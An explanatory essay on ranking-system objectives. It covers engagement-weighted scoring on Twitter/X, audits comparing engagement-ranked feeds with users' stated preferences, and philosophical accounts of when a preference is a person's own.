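# Human-centred objectives and defaults in ranking systems

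## What does a ranking system optimise, and what is its default?

A ranking system, which researchers also call a recommender system, is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as posts in a social feed, videos on a home page or products in a shop. Unlike a search engine, it can work without a query, choosing what to show first when someone opens an app. A large platform runs many of these systems, for the main feed, comment sections, notifications, autoplay and advertisements, and they may have different objectives.

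Every ranking system has an objective, the quantity it is designed to maximise. On most large social platforms, that quantity is some form of predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behaviour on the platform such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, gives the practical reason for this choice. A company may care about advertising revenue, user retention and perhaps civic goals, but these don't help software decide which of several hundred posts to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to trace a single placement to its effect months later. Likes and clicks arrive within seconds, and the platform learns for every post whether it got one, so it uses engagement as a stand-in for the larger goals.

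Platforms count different behaviours. Narayanan reports that in 2023 Facebook combined likes, reactions, reshares and comments under the name "Meaningful Social Interactions", while YouTube ranked videos by how long it expected a person to watch. Before 2012, YouTube had ranked them by how likely a person was to click. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread across the site, and the company changed the objective to watch time.

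### From billions of items to one screen

No platform can examine every item for every person each time an app opens, so platforms choose what to show in stages. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened, describes four. First, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then makes a fast, rough selection, cutting perhaps billions of items to hundreds or a few thousand. Ranking scores each remaining candidate. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for other reasons, such as stopping one author from filling the screen.

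Where people follow accounts, recent posts from those accounts are obvious candidates for ranking. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), platforms without followed accounts, such as Google News and Netflix, typically run a smaller, less accurate version of the ranking model over a large pool of items to find candidates. YouTube's home page and Instagram's Explore view work in roughly the same way.

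The ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate in each of several ways. It learns mostly from past behaviour. In Narayanan's summary, it bases its predictions on how similar users engaged with similar posts. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates behavioural data on more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, individual predictions are weak. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The models are better at finding posts that will be popular with many people or within a particular niche.

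X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusually full account of such a pipeline. Its May 2026 documentation describes how the "For You" feed draws on recent posts from accounts the person follows and on strangers' posts that a model retrieves because they resemble what the person engaged with before (X, 2026). Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then predicts fifteen possible actions for each remaining post. Further steps combine the predictions into scores, lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjust the scores of strangers' posts, and sort the posts.

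### The weighted score

The usual way of combining the predictions is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

Suppose a person has a 0.30 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 0.10 for a like and 0.05 for a reply.

| | Like weight 1, reply weight 10 | Like weight 1, reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 |
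| Post B | 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Shown first | B | A |

The person, the posts and the predictions are the same in both columns, but the order changes. A leads by 0.20 on likes and B leads by 0.04 on replies, so B ranks first whenever a reply counts for more than five likes. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so doubling both leaves the order unchanged. Someone has to decide whether a reply is worth more than five likes. That is a judgement about what matters, and more data about the two posts or better predictions can't settle it.

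Some platforms make this step less visible. As Moehring and colleagues explain, a platform can assign a set value to each type of past behaviour, such as a like or a follow, and train a neural network to predict the total value directly. The weights are then built into the training labels, but they reflect the same judgement.

In its March 2023 release, Twitter described a network of about 48 million parameters that took some 1,500 candidate tweets and estimated ten probabilities for each, including those of a like, a retweet, a reply, a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with, a meaningful click, negative feedback and a report. A worked example on the website *Engagement Weight Calculator* uses a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, which makes one reply worth 27 likes. At those weights, a 5% chance of a reply adds 0.675 points to a tweet's score and a 20% chance of a like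 adds 0.10, so post B would easily outrank post A.

Some of the weights were negative. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report therefore lowered a tweet's score by 0.369 points, slightly more than a 70% chance of a like raised it.

Accounts of Twitter's 2023 weights differ somewhat. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who said on the day of the release that a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that Twitter changed the figure. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the formula was not in the released code. Twitter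 stored it separately because engineers adjust it often, and had already updated the public file once by the time he wrote.

X published code in January 2026, but researchers complained that it was of little use for understanding how X works, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In August the company released much more, including the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today cites Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson's reading of the weights, in which copying a post's link counted for around 20 points, or 40 likes, and a reply, a quote or a share by private message counted for around 5 points. A reply was therefore worth about ten likes, compared with 27 in the calculator's 2023 figures.

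The list of predicted actions had also changed. Twitter's 2023 formula appeared not to predict dwelling, which means pausing on a tweet while scrolling. Narayanan welcomed this, arguing that optimising for dwelling spreads "trashy content" that people can't help looking at but would never choose to share. X's 2026 documentation includes dwelling among its fifteen predicted actions.

X has apparently kept changing the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the public code by an X user called Mick, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, when one "not interested" cancelled almost 79 likes. Mick also found a new rule that gives a post no points for predicted replies if X labels it as fishing for replies. He could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is, X has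 decided that some replies are not worth having, which a single weight on replies cannot express.

### Who sets the weights

Engineers and product teams at the platform set the weights, guided by short experiments called A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives a changed version of the product to a random share of its users and compares them with users who still have the old version. For example, a team that wants to raise the weight on replies from 2 to 10 might try the new weight on 1% of users for two weeks, and keep it if they open the app more often or stay longer than other users. Because users are assigned at random, the test provides good evidence about those two weeks, but it can't show whether some people would grow tired of the arguments in their feed and leave in the eighth month.

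Short tests fit the companies' incentives. Moehring and colleagues observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. They want platforms to also run holdout experiments, which withhold a change from some users for at least twelve months so that slow effects have time to appear.

A ranking system has an objective at two levels, in the formula that orders the feed and in the metric a team uses to judge that formula. A platform could add a well-meant term to the formula and leave the metric unchanged. If the team then kept only the later adjustments that raised time spent, the weights would probably drift back towards whatever raises it.

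The terms in a ranking score don't have to be about engagement. A platform can include a score for the item itself, such as how informative or toxic it is, or a prediction of how the person would answer a survey question like "Is this item worth your time?" Moehring and colleagues say that platforms often combine such predictions with engagement. A term can also serve the company and be unrelated to the viewer's reaction. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by a factor of between two and four, although according to the Knight First Amendment Institute article, doubling a tweet's score does not necessarily double its audience.

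### Personalisation and profiling

Personalisation means ordering items differently for each person, using data about that person. Personalisation and engagement ranking can each exist without the other, though critics of social media often treat them as the same thing. A chart of the day's most-liked videos, identical for everyone, is ranked by engagement but not personalised. A news app that orders stories by the topics each reader has chosen is personalised, and it can do this without predicting clicks.

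Profiling is a narrower term, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation uses for automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their interests and behaviour. A model that estimates a 0.05 chance that a particular user will reply to a particular post fits that description well. A follow-only feed shows posts only from accounts the person follows, usually newest first. It uses data about the person, the list of those accounts, but doesn't need to predict anything about them.

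Profiling can also infer traits that a platform never asked about. Narayanan recounts complaints from Netflix users that their thumbnails seemed to match their race. Black users, for example, saw a film advertised with two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan argues that both sides could be right, because a model can reconstruct something close to race from viewing history without anyone intending it.

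### Why there is always a default

A default is the option a person gets without choosing. On X, it is the "For You" feed, which appears when someone opens the app. The weights inside that feed are stronger defaults, because a user who can switch feeds still cannot change how much a reply counts in the ranking.

A ranking system must have some default, because the screen has to show something in some order. The order matters because people rarely reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Showing the newest posts first is also a default, and it favours whoever posts most often. Moehring and colleagues object that it rewards behaviour close to spam. Telling a ranking system what to avoid is not enough either. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that a rule against promoting false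 news gives no guidance on which of the remaining stories to select.

A platform would still influence which feed people use if it made every new user choose one before seeing anything. It would write the list of options, decide which goes first, and briefly describe each to people who had never tried any of them. Requiring a choice would still make a real difference, and some people would prefer it. Behavioural scientists use the term "choice architecture" for the way options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose. It includes whether the switch between feeds is on the home screen or four menus down, and whether the app remembers the choice the next day. The platform also has to decide what happens when someone closes the question without answering. If most people keep what they are given, as research on defaults in other settings suggests, that decision matters more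 than anything on the settings page.

### The proposal

The proposal under test is that a ranking system should, by default, have a human-centred objective, defined by what its users endorse on reflection rather than by predicted engagement alone. Stray and colleagues use a working definition of values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Moehring and colleagues come close to the whole proposal. They define long-term user value as outcomes that match a person's deliberate, forward-looking preferences rather than impulsive ones, and recommend it as the default for minors in the United States and for all users elsewhere. Under the proposal, a platform could still use engagement data and personalise feeds. The proposal rests on four assumptions, any of which could be false. They are that people have values about their feeds that are stable enough to find out, that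 a platform can turn those values into weights or something similar, that the resulting feed is better by the users' own standards than the one it replaces, and that a company or legislature can justify making this choice for someone who has expressed no view.

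## Does engagement show what people want?

The usual defence of engagement ranking relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they want. Someone who watches a cooking video to the end gives up a few minutes for it, but asking for more cooking videos in a survey requires no such sacrifice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists often trust choices over stated preferences, because what people say may not predict what they do and may depend on what they think the researcher wants to hear. Platforms also have far more data on behaviour than on survey answers.

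Inferring what people want from what they choose is safest when they have compared the options, as a shopper does with two coats. In a feed, the next post is already on the screen, and people decide in a moment whether to keep looking. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

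### A model of two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model this mathematically. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong comes from how it interprets their behaviour, not from greed. In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. They treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a philosophical assumption rather than a finding.

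The user sees one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, for as long as that self still wants to be there.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person moves on to the next one without deciding to. The paper calls this "moreishness".

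A visit has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is getting something out of the feed. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v̄ − W. Then the deliberate self has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

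benefit per visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the deliberate self wants five items per visit. The table shows the effect of making the platform's content harder to put down. In the third column, items are worth 2 on average. In the fourth, harder-to-put-down items are also somewhat better, with v̄ = 2 + 0.8p.

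| p | Items per visit | Benefit if v̄ stays at 2 | Benefit if v̄ rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | Stops visiting | Stops visiting |

With v̄ fixed, raising p from 0 to 0.8 nearly doubles usage and removes four fifths of the benefit. A team that judged its A/B tests by usage would count each increase in p as a success until p passed 5/6, when the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and prove that the value of p that maximises usage in this case leaves the user with zero benefit.

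The fourth column shows that driving p to zero would be the opposite mistake. A gripping story can be both harder to put down and more worthwhile, so this user would be worse off at p = 0 than at p = 0.5.

Usage can also rise without any impulsive behaviour. For example, with p = 0, a long series might cover the same ground as a short, useful instructional video but lower v̄ from 2 to 1.2 and raise q from 0.8 to 0.9. Usage then doubles from five items to ten, while the benefit falls from 5 to 2. The person still chooses deliberately but takes longer to get what they came for.

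The platform sees only the number of items per visit. Nine items could mean a benefit of 1, as in the table, or a benefit of 9, if p is zero and the deliberate self wants all nine. More item counts would not distinguish these cases, but users' responses to breaks might. Kleinberg and colleagues propose adding a suggested break to the feed. Someone who still wants to be there will carry on, while someone who is only hooked gets a chance to leave, so a large drop in usage after breaks would point to a high p.

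The model proves that engagement and benefit can diverge even on a well-meaning platform. It doesn't estimate p for any real feed, and it leaves out habit formation, which could make the divergence worse. Data from real feeds would be needed to tell whether they are more like chips or salad.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Many studies have found that emotional posts get more engagement, but we can learn little about ranking from this alone, because people choose whom to follow and some follow angry accounts. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological feed from the same accounts controls for that choice, but it doesn't show whether the ranking gives people what they want. A person might follow a columnist mainly for the furious posts and have no way to ask for only those. A ranking system that picked out those posts would be giving that person what they wanted.

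Milli and colleagues designed their audit to tell these possibilities apart by asking people about each tweet. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

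The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the scores vary in the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political out-group | +0.24 |
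| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, and the pattern held when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets' content.

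The last two rows matter most here. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement timeline than with the chronological one. If time spent were a good guide to what people want, they should also have said they wanted the engagement timeline's tweets. They said the reverse about political tweets and only barely preferred the engagement timeline overall, a small gain for a system that sifted some 1,500 candidates for each person. The overall result still counts against the view that engagement ranking gives people nothing they want, but the audit supports the narrower complaint that it serves people badly on politics.

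The study has some weaknesses. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%). It recorded each person's feed at one moment, and people rated every tweet, including ones they might have scrolled past. The ranking system also influenced the chronological timeline, since people follow accounts that the system has shown them and authors learn what gets a response. This could make the measured differences too small. The emotional effects may also fade. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant change in polarisation over periods of up to three months.

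### What happens if people get what they say they want?

Milli and colleagues used the same survey to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement timeline, the simulated feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between political groups.

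The feed became less partisan almost entirely because tweets from the reader's political opponents disappeared. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. There was no significant difference between the two timelines in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

This doesn't show that a real feed built on stated preferences would be an echo chamber. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had picked around half of them. That pool may have contained few civil posts from political opponents, though a platform could find some among its millions of posts. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to a political out-group, instead of at random. That greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own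 side. But someone has to choose that rule, and the users had not asked for it.

The simulation probably also overstated the benefits of ranking by stated preference. It ranked tweets by the answers people had just given about those same tweets, while a working system would have to predict answers for posts nobody has rated, and its predictions would often be wrong.

### Race and religion on Facebook

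Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, found the opposite pattern for a different kind of group. They theorise that snap decisions are more prejudiced than careful ones, so a ranking system trained on snap decisions will learn prejudices its users wouldn't endorse.

Researchers first ran a laboratory task in which 981 people chose films that strangers had recommended. They randomly assigned the strangers' names to signal race and gender. Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. The gap was 3.1 points for participants hurried by a clock counting down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained a ranking model on each set of choices. The model trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 slots higher than others, while the model trained on unhurried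 choices placed them about one slot higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant own-group preference in either condition, yet the model trained on hurried choices still favoured own-group recommendations by 3.3 slots. This can happen because a ranking turns small differences into an order. If a model predicts an 18.1% chance of a click for one group's posts and 17.9% for another's, and the posts are otherwise identical, every post from the first group ranks above every post from the second.

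The Facebook part of the study covered 662 users in the United States. Interviewers watched each person's screen over Zoom and recorded the first 60 posts in the News Feed, while the person rated friends' posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to"). At the same level of stated interest, posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 slots higher than other friends' posts. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 slots.

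For a smaller group of Americans, the researchers also recorded which posts people had recently reacted to or commented on. Friends of their own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts people said they most wanted to see and 59.9% of the last ten they had interacted with. Facebook's ranking fell in between, with 50.5% of the first ten posts it showed. A feed that followed people's stated preferences would have shown them more posts from friends of other races.

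As a check, Agan and colleagues examined "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, because people say they think harder about adding a friend than about liking a post. They found no detectable own-group bias there, which fits the theory. But the comparison is loose, because the survey asked how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much the user wanted to add them, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

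The News Feed result could be misleading because few people will tell an interviewer they'd rather not see posts from friends of another race. Agan and colleagues respond that participants did not know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed. Hiding a preference would also have required participants to keep a running tally across dozens of ratings. Deliberate concealment therefore seems unlikely, but participants' wish to think well of themselves may still have affected their ratings.

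Ranking by stated preference instead of engagement showed people more posts from the out-group when the groups were racial, but fewer when they were political. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference and not only a reflex. This is plausible, because many people would defend avoiding the other party's posts, but far fewer would defend avoiding posts by friends of another race. If the suggestion is right, asking people what they want removes only the biases they are ashamed of.

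### Newer audits of X

The ranking has changed more than once since 2023, so an audit from that year can't establish how the feed behaves now. Later work is mostly consistent with its findings. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) briefly reviews audits that found X amplifying low-credibility, political, emotionally charged and toxic posts.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarising content in the "For You" feed than in the chronological "Following" feed. Toxic content rose by 80.3% for left-leaning users but showed no significant change for right-leaning users. The "For You" feed also gave left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content, and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. These figures don't measure whether users wanted the content they were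 shown.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. The researchers surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 on 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. They then used a language model to label the values each post expressed. Among posts from accounts a person followed, they measured which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

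The study compared each person's ranking of the values with the feed's, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified were slightly opposed to people's own, at −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the claim that X's algorithm amplifies values opposed to its users' own is much better supported for Democrats than for users as a whole.

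Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the cause. People's likes correlated with their own values (0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans), as did their reposts (0.41 and 0.28), but their replies barely did (−0.07 and 0.06). Twitter's formula weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so Democrats who replied to posts they objected to could have caused the system to show them more such posts. The researchers say they have not tested this causally. The evidence is also thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, and the study had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, which suggests only about 65 replies.

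In the study, likes and reposts, which make up most engagement, went to posts that matched people's values. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), a news article about the study, that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they find agreeable.

People can also want posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares deeply about peace may want to read about a war, and someone who ranks hedonism last may enjoy videos of expensive dinners. A feed could therefore score badly on this measure and still please its users. The 2023 audit asked people about each tweet, so it addresses the question more directly, even though it is older. Another experiment on X, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let people configure their own value-based ranking and found that the resulting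 order did not correlate with the engagement feed's.

Asking people about single posts also misses what they want from the feed as a whole. Someone could want to see any one of ten posts about an election, but not all ten. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished the news that draws engagement from the news an ideal feed would put first. But they thought about the whole feed, weighing its balance of perspectives and trading trustworthiness against relevance. Some of their answers also reflected views about what other people should see.

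### What can be said for engagement

Despite these results, engagement is still useful evidence of what people want. People do spend time on things that matter to them, and a person who reads every post about their daughter's football club and skips every post about cryptocurrency gives the platform accurate information about their interests. Milli and colleagues describe engagement data as a valuable signal and want platforms to combine it with stated preferences. The likes and reposts in the study by Epstein and colleagues suggest that some kinds of engagement track people's values reasonably well. Part of the trouble on X may therefore come from the weight given to replies rather than from engagement as such.

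The economist Alex Tabarrok made a broader defence when Twitter was about to introduce its ranked timeline. He suggested that people think of the algorithm as an administrative assistant who sorts their letters, and remarked that few of those complaining would give up their junk-mail filters. *Facebook's algorithms are not your friend* (Farrell, 2016) quotes this argument and rejects it. The comparison shows why ranking is useful, but an assistant takes instructions and can ask whether the sorting was right. A system that learns only from which letters get opened would put the alarming ones on top.

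Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement is nearly the best a platform could do for its users when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A library of lectures might come close to meeting these conditions, but a general social feed, which mixes celebrity gossip with messages from old friends, probably doesn't.

A better defence of engagement is based on whether people come back. In the model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so someone who returns month after month must expect to gain from it. The number of people who return is therefore more informative than the length of their visits. Suppose a platform has two users, with v̄ at 2 and q at 0.8 as before. One has alternatives worth 1 per item and the other has alternatives worth 1.2. At p = 0.5, both visit and see six items each. If the platform raises p to 0.8, the first sees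 nine and the second leaves. A company that tracked only visit length would count this as an improvement, because the average among remaining users has risen by half, even though total usage has fallen from twelve items to nine.

If people keep returning to a feed and judge the value of their future visits correctly, the feed is better than their alternatives. Habit can prevent them from judging this correctly. Even when they do, the feed may be much worse than it could be. The user who stays gets a benefit of 1 but could have had 5. The worse someone's alternatives are, the more they will put up with. If the alternatives are worth only 0.5 per item, perhaps because all of that person's friends are on the platform, raising p from 0 to 0.9 cuts their benefit from 7.5 to 3, and they keep coming back.

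## When is a preference the user's own?

Someone who uses a feed for years may stop wanting anything better. If the platform then asks what they want to see, they will answer sincerely, but the feed may have shaped their answer as much as they did. A system that ranks by what people endorse therefore needs some account of when a preference is a person's own. Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, which roughly means governing your life by motives that are yours.

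### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of when a desire is a person's own in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt distinguishes people's first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as watch a video, from their second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. He calls the desire that actually moves someone to act their "will", and uses "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

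Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, a gambler's sister might want to feel the pull of betting videos without wanting a feed full of them.

Suppose Ruth stays up until one in the morning watching videos of strangers arguing in car parks, and wishes she didn't. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. It never does, but he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with two other addicts with the same physical dependence. One, the "wanton", may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. The other is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded.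 Ruth could have a wanton neighbour and a willing neighbour with exactly her viewing history. On Frankfurt's account, the willing neighbour has adopted the desire to watch as her own and Ruth has not, but a ranking system trained only on viewing history would treat all three alike.

Endorsement in this sense doesn't have to be high-minded. Frankfurt says second-order volitions need not express a moral view, and that people can form them capriciously. Someone might endorse watching arguments and wish they could stop reading a worthy newsletter about pensions. Endorsement doesn't have to be deliberate either. Some people want to act from kindness and do so without thinking about it, and a user who has never considered whether they want football videos may still endorse watching them.

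Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them. He uses the example of Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens. Odysseus gives up some liberty but keeps his autonomy, because the sailors are carrying out his own considered wish. If Ruth asked an app to lock at eleven, it would do the same for her. On Dworkin's view, a feed that matches what Ruth endorses today must also leave her able to think again and to act on her conclusion.

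### The regress objection

It isn't obvious why Ruth's wish to stop should count for more than her wish to watch. Both are desires, and calling one "second-order" gives it no authority. Ruth may also think her guilt about the videos is puritanical and want to be rid of it, which adds a third level. If a desire is hers only because she endorses it from one level up, that endorsement seems to need endorsing too, and so on without end.

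Frankfurt replies that the series of higher-order desires can end without being cut off arbitrarily. When a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, and no further question remains. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on their work can properly dismiss the question of whether they want to want to want this.

Watson objects that this gets the explanation backwards. Higher-order desires were supposed to explain what it is to identify with a desire, but they count only if the person already identifies with them. His own essay in the volume, "Free Agency", relies on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. Ruth's view that sleep matters more than car-park arguments is a judgement about what is worth doing, backed by reasons she can give, and not just a higher-order craving. The distinction suits the proposal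 for human-centred ranking, which is about values, and it suggests that people's reasons are worth collecting along with their ratings. But it doesn't explain when values are a person's own, and Watson concedes in a footnote that his account shares this problem with Frankfurt's.

The regress is a bigger problem for a theory of free will than for a platform, which needs only an answer that Ruth would still give after thinking again. Sometimes no such answer exists. Frankfurt accepts that a person with unresolved conflicts among their second-order desires may have no second-order volition at all. That person would still answer a survey, and the platform would then rank by a value it had helped to create.

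### Preferences that adapt to what is on offer

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, complain that treating recommendation as the prediction of preferences neglects where those preferences come from and how easily they change. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when a person has formed it because of the options available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) supplies the standard example, the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

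After three years in which her feed has rarely offered her a documentary, Ruth might find documentaries slow and no longer wish to stop watching arguments. By Frankfurt's test, her desire to watch arguments would have become her own. Watson raises the same difficulty with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are conditioned to like their lives and might well approve of every motive they have.

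Frankfurt's account doesn't rule this out. He considers a willing addict whose addiction someone else deliberately caused, and concludes that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking. Even if that is right and Ruth is responsible for what she watches, it doesn't follow that the platform can cite her approval in its own defence.

One possible fix is to look at how the person came to have the desire. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates "structural" accounts such as Frankfurt's from "procedural" ones, including Dworkin's and John Christman's. Dworkin requires that nobody produced the endorsement by deception or manipulation. Christman, in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), asks whether the person would have resisted developing the desire if they had paid attention to the process. Ruth would surely have resisted if she had foreseen her next three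 years, but someone whose feed slowly gave them a taste for chess probably would not have.

Donald Bruckner, in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal can tell the good ones from the bad. This test works well for a forty-year-old who no longer wants to be a professional footballer, but badly for Ruth, because the feed may have altered her appraisal along with her tastes.

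Still, every preference has a cause, so having one can't disqualify a preference. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a view on which nobody is free of social and cultural influence, but people can get enough distance from their basic values to examine them. Exposure to alternatives is therefore important in a ranking system. If Ruth has recently seen some good documentaries and still prefers the arguments, her preference is better evidence than if she hasn't seen a documentary for three years.

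### "As judged by themselves"

Behavioural economists have run into the same problem. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend arranging options to steer people without taking any option away. They add that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", so that its designers don't simply impose their own values.

Sunstein defended the condition in a 2018 article, "Better Off, as Judged by Themselves". The condition is easy to apply when people already know what they want, as when a satnav directs a driver to an address. It also works fairly well when people admit to a self-control problem, as Ruth does at the start. But Sunstein concedes that it may give no single answer when the nudge affects what people prefer, because they might approve of whichever outcome they got. Feeds constantly produce such cases. Someone whose feed introduces them to jazz may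 be glad of it a year later, but they might have been just as glad if it had introduced them to chess instead.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that makes mistakes. On this picture, correcting the mistakes reveals the person's true preferences. Infante and colleagues see no evidence that the inner agent exists. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, the customer might still want whichever is in front, because being drawn to the food one sees first isn't an error of reasoning. There may therefore be no context-free preference for economists to recover.

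Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones, and the argument is an objection to that view. It is also an objection to any platform's claim to have computed what its users "really" want, since a ranking always puts something first.

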